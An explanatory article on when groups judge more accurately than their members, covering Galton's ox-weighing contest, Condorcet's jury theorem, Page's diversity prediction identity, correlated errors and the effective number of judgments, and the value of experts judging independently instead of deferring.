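# Independent judgment and the accuracy of groups

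## Why a group can be more accurate than its members

People often trust the collective opinions of juries, committees, panels of forecasters and scientific fields more than the opinion of any one member. Statisticians, political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have studied when that trust makes sense. Their best-known finding, called "the wisdom of crowds", is that the average of many people's estimates of a quantity is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. The usual explanation is that different people make different mistakes, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel. This works only if the mistakes differ, and they stop differing when people copy one another or all follow the same few people. Researchers are therefore interested in independent judgments, meaning judgments that people form without knowing or adopting what others in the group think.

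### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and analysed the remaining 787. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8 percent. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) used Galton's worksheets to correct these figures to 1,208 and 1,197 pounds. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight.

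Individual guessers did much worse. About half of them guessed below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds, although Galton noted that they included butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert. The average was exactly right partly by luck. Given how widely the guesses varied, the average of 787 independent guesses with no shared bias would typically miss by about 2 pounds.

### Shared bias and personal error

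A person's error has two parts. Shared bias is the part everyone in the group has in common. Personal error is the rest, which differs from person to person and averages zero over the population the group comes from.

Suppose that everyone at a show knows only smaller cattle and so guesses 10 pounds too low, and that personal errors with a standard deviation of 30 pounds come on top. Averaging the guesses averages the errors. The average of many errors of "10 too low" is still 10 too low, while the personal errors partly cancel. If they are unrelated to one another, their contribution to the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of people, *n*:

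expected squared error of the average = (shared bias)² + (variance of personal error) / *n*

For one guesser this gives 100 + 900 = 1,000, a typical miss of about 32 pounds. For nine guessers it gives 100 + 100 = 200, or about 14 pounds. For nine hundred it gives 101, or about 10 pounds, and adding more people barely reduces the miss. Lecture slides by Scott Page, a political scientist and economist at the University of Michigan, add a term for positive correlation between personal errors, which makes the gain smaller still.

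The blog post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* points out that if people judge a distance from a map whose projection is off by 100 km, even an infinitely large crowd may be wrong by 100 km.

The error that members of a group share can change direction from one question to the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of repeated answers from AI models, distinguishes a constant bias across all questions from an error common to all the answers to one question. Averaging the answers to a question removes neither. A panel can therefore show no overall bias, because it is too high as often as it is too low, even though its members share an error on each question.

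### Majority votes

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The basic form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is better than one half, and that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

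If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 percent of the time, in a group of eleven 75 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. When voters do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

The theorem's hardest claim to believe is that a very large group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem to a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely right than wrong. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so their votes are close to independent only if one takes that shared evidence as given. But some evidence is misleading. When an honest-seeming witness lies, each juror is more likely wrong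 than right, and enlarging the jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. In a version of the theorem that allows for this, the accuracy of a very large group approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence misleads one time in ten and otherwise points the right way, a jury of a million still errs about one time in ten.

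### The diversity prediction identity

A different piece of mathematics needs no assumptions about independence or competence. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If the true value is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 125, their average is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The estimates lie 25, 5 and 20 away from their own average, so their variance is 350. The squared error of the group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance: 375 − 350 = 25.

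The squared error of a group's average estimate can never exceed the average squared error of its members. Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. If we square these sums and average them, the cross terms vanish because differences from an average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of the group average plus the variance of the estimates, which is never negative.

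Page illustrated the identity with seven forecasters who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick the top dozen players in the 2005 draft. Their squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3, and the variance of their forecasts was 102.9. The average of their forecasts had a squared error of 34.4, lower than any individual's. Page concluded that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and called this a mathematical fact.

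That conclusion reads too much into a subtraction. One cannot raise the variance and hold the average error fixed, because both come from the same estimates. Here is the example again, with one estimate changed at a time:

| Estimates (truth = 100) | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 65, 110, 125 | 100 | 650 | 650 | 0 |
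| 80, 110, 155 | 115 | 1,175 | 950 | 225 |

Both changes add diversity, but one makes the average perfect and the other makes its squared error nine times as large. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) points out that the identity is a form of Pythagoras' theorem and constructs a case in which diversity more than triples while the squared error of the average grows more than fortyfold. He also notes that Page argued in a lecture that a large crowd error requires low diversity, which does not follow. Page is more careful in a later book, which Romaniega quotes, where he warns against simply picking the most diverse group, since its members must have a higher average error. Machine-learning researchers, who combine the outputs of many models, call the same result the ambiguity decomposition, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*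 (2023) treats diversity as one component of a combined model's error, alongside bias and variance.

Whether more diverse groups are more accurate is an empirical question. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked students at the University of São Paulo to guess three quantities; 105 students guessed the one involving a jar, and 139 guessed the other two.

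| Task | True value | Average guess | Error of the average | Guessers whom the average beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in a jar | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% |
| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% |

They then drew thousands of random subgroups from the guesses and compared each subgroup's spread with the error of its average. For the jar, the correlation was close to zero at every group size they reported, between −0.005 and 0.07, and the results for the book were similar. For the strip, the correlation fell from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of sixty. They concluded that diversity does not predict a crowd's accuracy.

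These experiments are a weak test of diversity. The subgroups came from one pool of guesses, so some had a wider spread by chance, not because anyone had recruited people who think differently. For a bell-shaped pool, elementary statistics predicts a correlation of about zero between a subgroup's spread and its accuracy anyway. The experiments are therefore evidence against treating a wide spread as a sign of accuracy, but they don't show whether recruiting people with different methods helps.

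The jar shows the effect of shared bias more clearly. The chance that a subgroup's average landed within 5 percent of the truth peaked at 14 percent, for groups of five. With twenty or more guesses, it was lower than for a single guess picked at random, because the averages of larger groups clustered more tightly around 531. This is consistent with the identity, which concerns squared error. A rule that rewards only near hits can favor single guesses, which vary widely, over a steady average that is sure to miss. *The Error of Crowds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the identity also doesn't carry over to probabilities scored by their logarithm, a common way to grade forecasts.

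In a follow-up, *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) conceded that the earlier subgroups were not independent of one another and turned to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict American economic indicators every quarter. In forecasts of economic output, more disagreement went with more error, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. This does not mean that panels should be uniform, because hard periods probably produce both wide disagreement and large errors, and simulated forecasters with no bias showed the same pattern. Over 8,650 sets of forecasts, the average beat most of the economists 67 percent of the time and all of them 1.7 percent of the time. If the forecasters had been unbiased and independent, with the same spread, simulations show that the average would have beaten most of them 99.8 percent of the time and all of them 16.3 percent of the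 time. The gap reflects errors that the real economists shared, whether from a lasting bias or from events that none of them foresaw.

### Three meanings of independence

People use "independent" for at least three things, and a group can have one without the others.

The formulas assume statistical independence, which means that knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes can make people's judgments alike without any contact between them. Many people assume that group members who haven't talked are independent, which the encyclopedia calls a tempting mistake. Two judges who have never met may have read the same witness report or learned the same method, and a hot, noisy room can impair both in the same way. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove these common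 causes.

Talking doesn't always ruin a group's estimate. James Surowiecki, whose 2004 book made Galton's contest famous, wrote in a comment on Farrell's blog post *Collective Wisdom* (2011) that the people guessing the ox's weight were chatting and calling out their guesses. He cited no record of this, and Galton wrote only that oratory had not influenced them. But Surowiecki also argued, plausibly, that hearing many differing opinions does less harm than giving too much weight to one or a few.

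Not deferring is another form of independence. To defer is to adopt someone's conclusion because they hold it, without weighing the evidence oneself. A reader can defer to a forecaster she has never met. Two colleagues who argue every day are not deferring if each weighs the evidence the other offers. The colleagues' errors will probably grow more alike as they share evidence, though each may also become more accurate.

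Deference makes a group less accurate when other members don't know it has happened. In an example adapted from *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Adam puts the chance of some event at 80 percent and Beatrice puts it at 40. After hearing Adam's estimate, Beatrice moves to 60, while Adam stays at 80. Charlie's own estimate is 40. He averages it with the two figures he hears and gets 60, but the three original estimates average about 53. Adam's estimate has half the weight in Charlie's answer instead of a third, because Charlie counted it once directly and again as part of Beatrice's figure. He could have avoided this if Beatrice had told him her original estimate.

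### Estimating and searching

The groups discussed so far estimate a fact, such as a weight, a verdict or a probability. Groups also search for things, such as a proof, a design or a better theory, and independence helps them in a different way. The psychologist Ivan Steiner drew this distinction in 1972, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) put it into formulas. In what Steiner called a compensatory task, the group averages its members' answers and errors cancel, so nobody has to know who is right. In a disjunctive task, one member has to find the answer and the group has to recognize it. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This formula gives the simplest argument for pursuing rival approaches. If thirty researchers each have an independent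 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 percent, but if all thirty try the same idea, and it works for all or for none, the chance is only 5 percent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič put questions calling for rough numerical estimates to teams of up to thirty copies of an AI language model, and compared each team's average answer with its best one. They averaged the results over several models. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the truth on 31.6 percent of questions, and the average of thirty copies did so on 33.4 percent. On 57.3 percent of questions, at least one of the thirty came that close. Averaging helped little because errors common to all the copies made up about 87 percent of the squared error. A group able to pick out the good answer would have gained much more, but averaging cannot do that. Copies of one model are an extreme case of common training, so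 human groups should gain more from averaging.

Searching also differs from averaging in that people can gain by building on each other's work. Farrell quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who points out that if averaging unrelated guesses explained the success of science, science would progress faster if scientists stopped reading each other's papers. *The Logic of Diversity* (Shalizi 2005) describes an alternative, a model by Page and the economist Lu Hong in which problem solvers take turns, each starting where the last got stuck. Because they think differently, they get stuck in different places, and the group gets further than its members would alone, even though every attempt depends heavily on the one before. Romaniega objects that the model assumes its conclusion, since it stipulates that no solver ever makes a solution worse and that for every imperfect solution, someone in the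 pool can improve it. That is a good reason not to treat the model's result as evidence about real teams, but building on each other's work can still help when people can check whether a step is an improvement.

The same group may need different habits for making estimates and for finding better methods. A laboratory that wants to know how likely a method is to work learns most from its members' estimates if it collects them before anyone has discussed the question. But when it is looking for a better method, it loses a great deal if its members never discuss their ideas with each other.

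## Counting how many independent judgments a group has

When people tend to make similar errors, the average of their estimates is less accurate than the average of the same number of independent estimates. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective number of judgments, which is the number of independent judgments whose average would be equally accurate. It depends on the size of the group and on the error correlation, *r*, which measures how closely two people's errors move together. An *r* of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means they are identical.

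### Averaging correlated estimates

Take *n* people whose errors average zero, each with a variance of σ², and let every pair of errors have the same correlation *r*. To get the variance of the group's average, square the sum of the errors and divide by *n*². The square contains *n* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average. It also contains *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which one person's error multiplies another's, each worth *r*σ² on average. This gives:

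variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *k* independent estimates would have a variance of σ² / *k*. The two variances are equal when *k* is the effective number:

effective number of judgments = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For fifty forecasters with an error correlation of 0.3, this is 50 / 15.7, or about 3.2. Recruiting more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never pass 1/*r*, which here is 3.3. Even weak correlations are expensive in a large group:

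| Members | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Ignoring the correlation makes people overconfident. If each of the fifty forecasters typically misses by 10 points, someone who treats them as independent will expect their average to miss by about 1.4 points. At a correlation of 0.3, their average typically misses by 5.6 points.

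Much of the early theory comes from two decision analysts, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) modeled how to merge experts' probability distributions when the experts are not independent. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. When *r* is 0.3, the second forecaster adds 0.54 of an independent judgment, the tenth adds 0.06 and the fiftieth adds 0.003.

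Real groups rarely have the same correlation between every pair of members. If members are equally reliable, the formula still gives the right answer for a simple average when *r* is the mean correlation over all pairs. For example, a group might have forty forecasters from one school of thought and ten from another, with a correlation of 0.5 within each school and none between them. The mean correlation is about 0.34, so the fifty are worth 2.9 independent forecasters. Adding another member of the larger school would lower that figure slightly, because the average would give more weight to that school's shared errors. Averaging each school first and then weighting the two results equally raises the figure for the original fifty to 3.8.

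### Correlated votes

Correlation also matters for majority votes. Condorcet's theorem assumes independence, but Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a version of it survives some dependence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his result as a minimum for the chance that the majority is right. If every voter is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, and every pair of votes has the same correlation, the minimum simplifies to:

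chance of a correct majority ≥ *k* / (*k* + *c*), where *c* = *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)²

Here *k* is again the effective number. For voters who are right 60 percent of the time, *c* is 24, so a group worth 1,000 independent voters is right at least 98 percent of the time. For a group worth 3.3, the minimum is 12 percent, which is useless because a single voter is right 60 percent of the time. The real chance can be well above the minimum. Ladha's result is more informative about very large groups. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100 percent if the effective number keeps growing with the group. With a fixed positive correlation, the effective number levels off, and the result no longer guarantees that the majority approaches certainty.

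Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extended this to averages, votes among several options and many other ways of combining opinions. His main condition is that the average covariance between members' errors must shrink to zero as the group grows. (Covariance is correlation before one adjusts for the size of the errors.)

A group can meet this condition even when some members' errors are quite strongly correlated. If each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of ten close colleagues and none with anyone else's, a thousand people are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and a hundred thousand to about 16,700. Pivato proves that the condition holds when people's errors correlate only with those of their direct contacts, as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the group. It also holds after discussion, provided no member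 has too much influence.

A source that everyone uses does more harm, because it connects every pair of members. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say that this happens in arguably all courtrooms and in many expert panels. Pivato summarizes their result as showing that even a very large population can't be more reliable than the few sources all its members rely on.

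People can make the same error without talking to each other. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) describes a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007, as the American housing market starts to drop, whether a recession is coming. The government prevents the advisers from communicating and adopts the majority view. But they all read the same public figures, and if these make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. The advisers may also share a mistaken theoretical assumption, and keeping them apart corrects neither the assumption nor the misleading figures.

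For votes, unlike averages, the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how accurate the group is. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes this point in reviewing earlier theorems. For example, two groups could each have 101 members who are right 60 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. In the first group, everyone copies a single member on three questions in ten and votes independently on the rest. The majority is right about 87 percent of the time. In the second group, nobody copies anyone, but half the questions are misleading. Each member is right 87 percent of the time on the ordinary questions and 33 percent of the time on the misleading ones. The majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about half the time, less often than a single member.

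Both groups have an effective number of 3.3, so anyone relying on a majority vote also needs some idea of how often the evidence misleads the whole group. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) warn that larger crowds can do worse even when most questions are easy. If six questions in ten are easy, and members are right 95 percent of the time on those and 45 percent of the time on the misleading ones, one member is right 75 percent of the time overall, but a very large group is right only 60 percent of the time.

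### Estimating the correlation from past errors

The most direct way to estimate *r* is to compare people's past answers to questions whose true answers are now known. Say two analysts answered the same 200 yes-or-no questions and each got 40 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 questions. Suppose both were wrong on 20. The correlation is the share of questions both got wrong minus the share expected by chance, divided by the variance of one analyst's errors, which gives (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. The *r* in the formula is the average of these correlations over all pairs in the group.

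Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this method to nine AI models, using the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. The models judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs related to each other, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A second calculation, which uses the strongest common pattern in the table of correlations and doesn't assume that they are all equal, gave 2.16.

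Judges may err together because some questions are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. The average correlation was 0.06 after shuffling, compared with 0.39 before, so difficulty measured this way explained little of the original correlation. The cause doesn't change how accurate the panel was, but it matters to anyone trying to improve the panel, because replacing the judges won't help if the errors come from hard questions.

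Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. These estimates are probably too high. The correct answer was by definition what most annotators said, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

For numerical estimates, one subtracts the true value from each estimate and correlates the errors across questions. The correlation ignores each person's average error, so a panel whose members all guess 10 pounds too low on average can still have an *r* of zero. The panel's average error is therefore worth checking too.

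Forecasters' shared errors include those caused by events nobody could have foreseen. If an earthquake upsets every economic forecast for a year, all the forecasters miss in the same direction, however independently they worked. A high *r* among forecasters is a good reason to be less confident in their average, but it doesn't prove that they copied each other. Recruiting more varied forecasters can't remove the part of the error that comes from unforeseeable events.

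Short records also give unreliable estimates. With 25 questions, an estimated correlation of 0.3 between two people has a standard error of about 0.18. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because all the pairs answered the same questions. This uncertainty matters because fifty people are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones if *r* is 0.1 and only 2 if it is 0.5. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions. Few human panels have answered that many, and twenty questions about the same election are much less informative than twenty unrelated ones.

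### Tracing shared sources

Groups that work on new or distant questions may have no useful record. The alternative is to ask each member what their estimate rests on, such as data, methods, teachers and other people's conclusions, and see how much of it overlaps. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine the opinions of experts who are dependent because they share information.

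In a simple case, every expert averages ten equally informative pieces of evidence, six of which everyone shares. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then 6/10, or 0.6. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) treats copying similarly, translating an opinion leader's influence into correlations between voters. If each member adopts the leader's answer half the time, at random, and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, the correlation between any two followers is 0.25.

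Knowing which evidence experts share can improve a group's estimate as well as lower one's confidence in it. Fifty experts with six common pieces of evidence and four private ones each have 206 different pieces in total, about as many as 21 experts with nothing in common. Yet the average of their estimates is only as accurate as that of 1.6 experts with nothing in common, because the six common pieces make up 60 percent of every estimate and so 60 percent of the average. Someone who sees only the estimates can't do better than that. If the experts also disclose their evidence, the person combining it can count each common piece once and recover the accuracy that averaging loses. Real evidence seldom divides this neatly, but a group that relies heavily on shared sources will probably gain more from disclosing evidence than from adding members.

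Affiliations are a poor substitute for tracing sources, at least among AI models. Kohli found that models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that model family did not explain the errors its ten judges shared.

A manager can also ask knowledgeable people to guess the correlation. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested several ways of eliciting such guesses in experiments. Direct guesses varied less than correlations calculated from other kinds of answers. Experience with the subject and training in the method helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also help. Because these guesses are rough, it makes sense to calculate the effective number for a low, a middle and a high value of *r*.

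### Why agreement proves little

One can't infer the correlation between people's errors from how often they agree, because accurate people agree often even when their errors are independent. Two diagnosticians with independent errors agree on 90.5 percent of yes-or-no cases if each is right 95 percent of the time, but on only 52 percent if each is right 60 percent of the time. Pivato gives the extreme case of two perfectly reliable voters, who always vote alike but have no covariance between their errors because they make none.

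The accuracy of a large majority varies widely from one field to another. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine data sets. Forty dermatologists judging 108 skin lesions were almost always right when nearly all of them agreed. When people judged whether a beep or a light had lasted longer than half a second, even a slim majority was almost always right. The data on fantasy football, a game scored on the performances of real players, covered 6,335 choices between two players. Experts were right only about 60 percent of the time even when they overwhelmingly agreed, and majorities below about 80 percent did no better than chance.

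Part of that difference must be luck, since a lesion is already cancerous or harmless when the doctor sees it, while the football players have yet to play. The experts may also have relied on the same statistics or on each other. An outsider can't separate these explanations by looking at the size of the majorities, but can at least use a record of how often near-unanimous answers were wrong to judge how far to trust the next one.

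### Why averaging often wins anyway

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) found that averaging is usually better than trying to pick the best expert, even when the effective number of judgments is low. The paper defines a crowd as wise if a weighted or simple average of its judgments is closer to the truth than the judgment of a member picked at random, where some members may be more likely to be picked than others. It allowed for both bias and correlation, and concluded that someone picking a single member would have to choose a highly skilled judge almost every time to beat the simple average.

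The fifty forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 show why. Their average has 31 percent of the squared error of a typical member. Suppose a manager could instead consult a star forecaster with only 20 percent of a typical member's error, but might choose an ordinary forecaster by mistake. She would have to choose the star at least 86 percent of the time to do better than the average. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the panel, but nobody could identify that model without the correct answers.

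This finding is compatible with the effective-number formula. Beating a randomly chosen member is easy. If every member is equally likely to be chosen, the diversity prediction identity guarantees that the squared error of the group's average is no larger than the expected squared error of the chosen member. The average of fifty correlated forecasters can be the best estimate available even if it deserves only as much confidence as the average of three independent ones.

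Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that crowds do best when their members' judgments systematically differ as much as possible, rather than when they are independent, because the errors then offset each other. Their reanalysis of data from two published studies confirmed this. In the formula, offsetting errors make *r* negative and the effective number larger than the head count, so two people with a correlation of −0.5 count as four independent people. In an extreme example for votes from Arrhenius and Markström, a bare majority of jurors is right every time, and chance decides which jurors are in it. The jury is therefore always right, even though each juror is right only slightly more than half the time.

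Large groups can't have strongly negative correlations between all their members, because two people who both err in the opposite direction from a third err in the same direction as each other. For fifty people, the lowest possible mean correlation is about −0.02. Negative correlation between opposing camps is more realistic. Suppose there are two camps of 25, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each. If the correlation between the camps is also 0.5, the fifty people are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. If it is zero, they are equivalent to 3.8, and if it is −0.3, to 9.1. Pivato sees this as an argument for a free press and adversarial trials, though he cautions that the harm from correlation within each faction may outweigh the benefit of opposition between them. Arrhenius and Markström leave open whether one can create negative correlations on purpose, for example by choosing jurors with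 different moral outlooks.

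## Deciding who should judge for themselves and who should defer

Groups are most accurate when their members make different mistakes, but a member who just wants to be right will often do best by copying a better judge. Suppose a group decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each member is right 60 percent of the time. A leader who announces her opinion but doesn't vote is right 80 percent of the time. Any member who copies her improves from 60 to 80 percent. If everyone copies her, the group is also right 80 percent of the time, whatever its size. If everyone votes independently, the group's accuracy depends on how many members it has:

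| Members voting independently | 9 | 17 | 51 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the majority is right | 73% | 80% | 93% | 98% |

A group of nine should copy the leader, but a group of 101 makes about ten times as many mistakes by copying her as by voting independently.

A little copying does no harm. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 for the leader and 3 to 2 for a member, so her vote should carry about 3.4 times the weight of a member's. In a group of 101, the first three members who copy her make the majority slightly more accurate, and further copying makes it less accurate. With 20 copying, the group is right about 87 percent of the time, and with 30 about 81 percent, hardly better than the leader alone. But the thirtieth member to copy her gains as much personal accuracy as the first.

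Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) explain in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* that members who care only about the group's accuracy can fall into the same trap. If everyone else votes independently, one member's vote changes the result only when the others split evenly. The others' votes then cancel out, so the member has only their own judgment and the leader's to compare, and the leader's is better. If every member reasons this way, the group just repeats the leader's answer. No member can then fix this alone, because a single dissenting vote doesn't change the result.

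The case for independent voting assumes that members' errors are unrelated. Even a weak correlation can undermine it if most members get some of the same questions wrong. Suppose each member is right 37 percent of the time on three questions in ten and 70 percent of the time on the rest, or 60 percent overall. The correlation between any two members' errors is only about 0.1, but a majority of 101 members is right only about 70 percent of the time, so the group would do better to copy a leader who is right more often than that. A manager therefore needs some evidence that members make different mistakes before telling a hundred people to ignore a good leader.

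### How people vote when they can follow an expert

Kawamura and Vlaseros tested this situation in a laboratory at the University of Edinburgh. Committees of seven or fifteen people had to say which of two boxes held a prize. Each member saw a private hint that was right 65 percent of the time, and the whole committee saw a public hint that was right 70 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, members of the larger committees should have followed their private hint 97 percent of the time, which would have made the committee right 89 percent of the time, but they followed it 31 percent of the time. The majority sided with the public hint in every round, so the committee was as accurate as the public hint.

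People hardly changed this behavior over sixty rounds with feedback. Fifteen-person committees that saw no public hint did significantly better than those that saw one. The difference was not significant for seven-person committees, partly because some members who saw no public hint voted against their own private hint.

Prestige can't explain the result, because the instructions described the better hint only as "public information", and participants knew exactly how accurate it was. In a questionnaire, most of them severely underestimated how much accuracy a majority gains by pooling weak hints. The minority who understood this could not change the outcome. Members of a real group may well defer even more, because they face a respected colleague and don't know anyone's exact accuracy.

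### Independent judgment as a service to others

Some philosophers have criticized the wish to judge for oneself as selfish or arrogant. Hazlett (2016) replies in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* that this wish benefits other people. An earlier draft, *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, describes a villain who will free a group of hostages only if they solve an arithmetic problem. The hostages agree to work separately and compare answers, but one of them, Elinor, watches lectures instead and copies her neighbor's answer.

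Elinor's copied answer is as likely to be right as one she worked out herself, assuming her neighbor is as good at arithmetic as she is. But copying makes the group less reliable. If five hostages work independently and each is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If one copies another, this falls to 90 percent, the same as for three hostages working independently.

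Hazlett extends the argument to elections. People who believe things on each other's say-so tend to vote alike, which makes majorities of competent voters less reliable. Society therefore benefits when voters form their own beliefs, although other considerations, such as the time it takes, can outweigh the benefit. The argument covers only voters who do better than chance, and Hazlett says the rest should defer to someone competent or abstain.

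He also makes an exception for following an opinion leader who has no vote, provided people don't follow blindly. That condition is essential because a large group that blindly copies a leader loses most of its advantage even if she has no vote, as in the opening example.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), applies similar reasoning to experts. An expert may have colleagues who are as reliable as she is, so deciding for herself needn't make her more accurate. But laypeople and specialists in other fields can't assess the evidence, so they have to rely on what the experts agree on. Agreement is better evidence when the experts reached it separately, so an expert who decides for herself makes the consensus more useful to everyone else. Her colleagues' arguments can still change her mind, as long as she doesn't simply defer.

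Dellsén's later essay *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* (2021) illustrates this with the 97 percent consensus among climate scientists that human activity contributes to global warming. He writes that these scientists largely evaluate the theory for themselves, often with different kinds of evidence. If thousands of them had instead simply taken the word of the few powerful scientists who proposed it, their agreement would give an outsider no additional reason to believe it. The duty to evaluate a theory for oneself applies only to people whom others might consult on the question, so a climate scientist should normally defer on epidemiology.

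Dellsén also offered a mathematical proof that agreement among experts is more reliable when the experts are more independent. He compared a more independent group with a less independent one, assuming that members of both are individually equally likely to accept a hypothesis and that both groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the conclusion depends on the second assumption. Less independent experts agree more often overall, so if they agree no more often when the hypothesis is true, they must agree more often when it is false. Assuming instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis would reverse the conclusion.

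Take pairs of experts who are each right 80 percent of the time and who assess hypotheses half of which are true:

| Pair of experts | Both accept a true hypothesis | Both accept a false one | Chance that it is true if both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Dependent, all extra agreement on falsehoods | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Dependent, all extra agreement on truths | 76% | 4% | 95% |
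| One copies the other half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |

Random copying adds equally to both kinds of agreement, which makes agreement weaker evidence. Dellsén's conclusion therefore holds for the deference he worried about, even though his proof doesn't establish it for dependence in general. Wright describes a harmless kind of dependence, in which two experts explain to each other why various alternatives must be wrong and so reach a truth neither could have established alone.

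Wright's own argument for independence is that experts with different skills notice different errors. When an expert simply accepts a colleague's conclusion, the group loses the objections she might have raised and is more likely to accept something false. This is a claim about how groups reason, not a theorem. It implies that independence helps less when experts have the same teachers and methods, because they will raise much the same objections.

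Experts can disagree openly without thinking for themselves. Dellsén describes a community in which two people disagree and everyone else follows one or the other. The community may split exactly in half, but it contains only two judgments. If the followers assessed the evidence themselves, many might reach the same conclusion, and the disagreement would shrink.

### Good habits for one researcher can fail a group

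Deference also affects which theories researchers test. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) examines the claim that rational people can form an irrational group and that irrational people can form a rational one. "Independence" here means that good advice for an individual is not necessarily good advice for a group, and vice versa.

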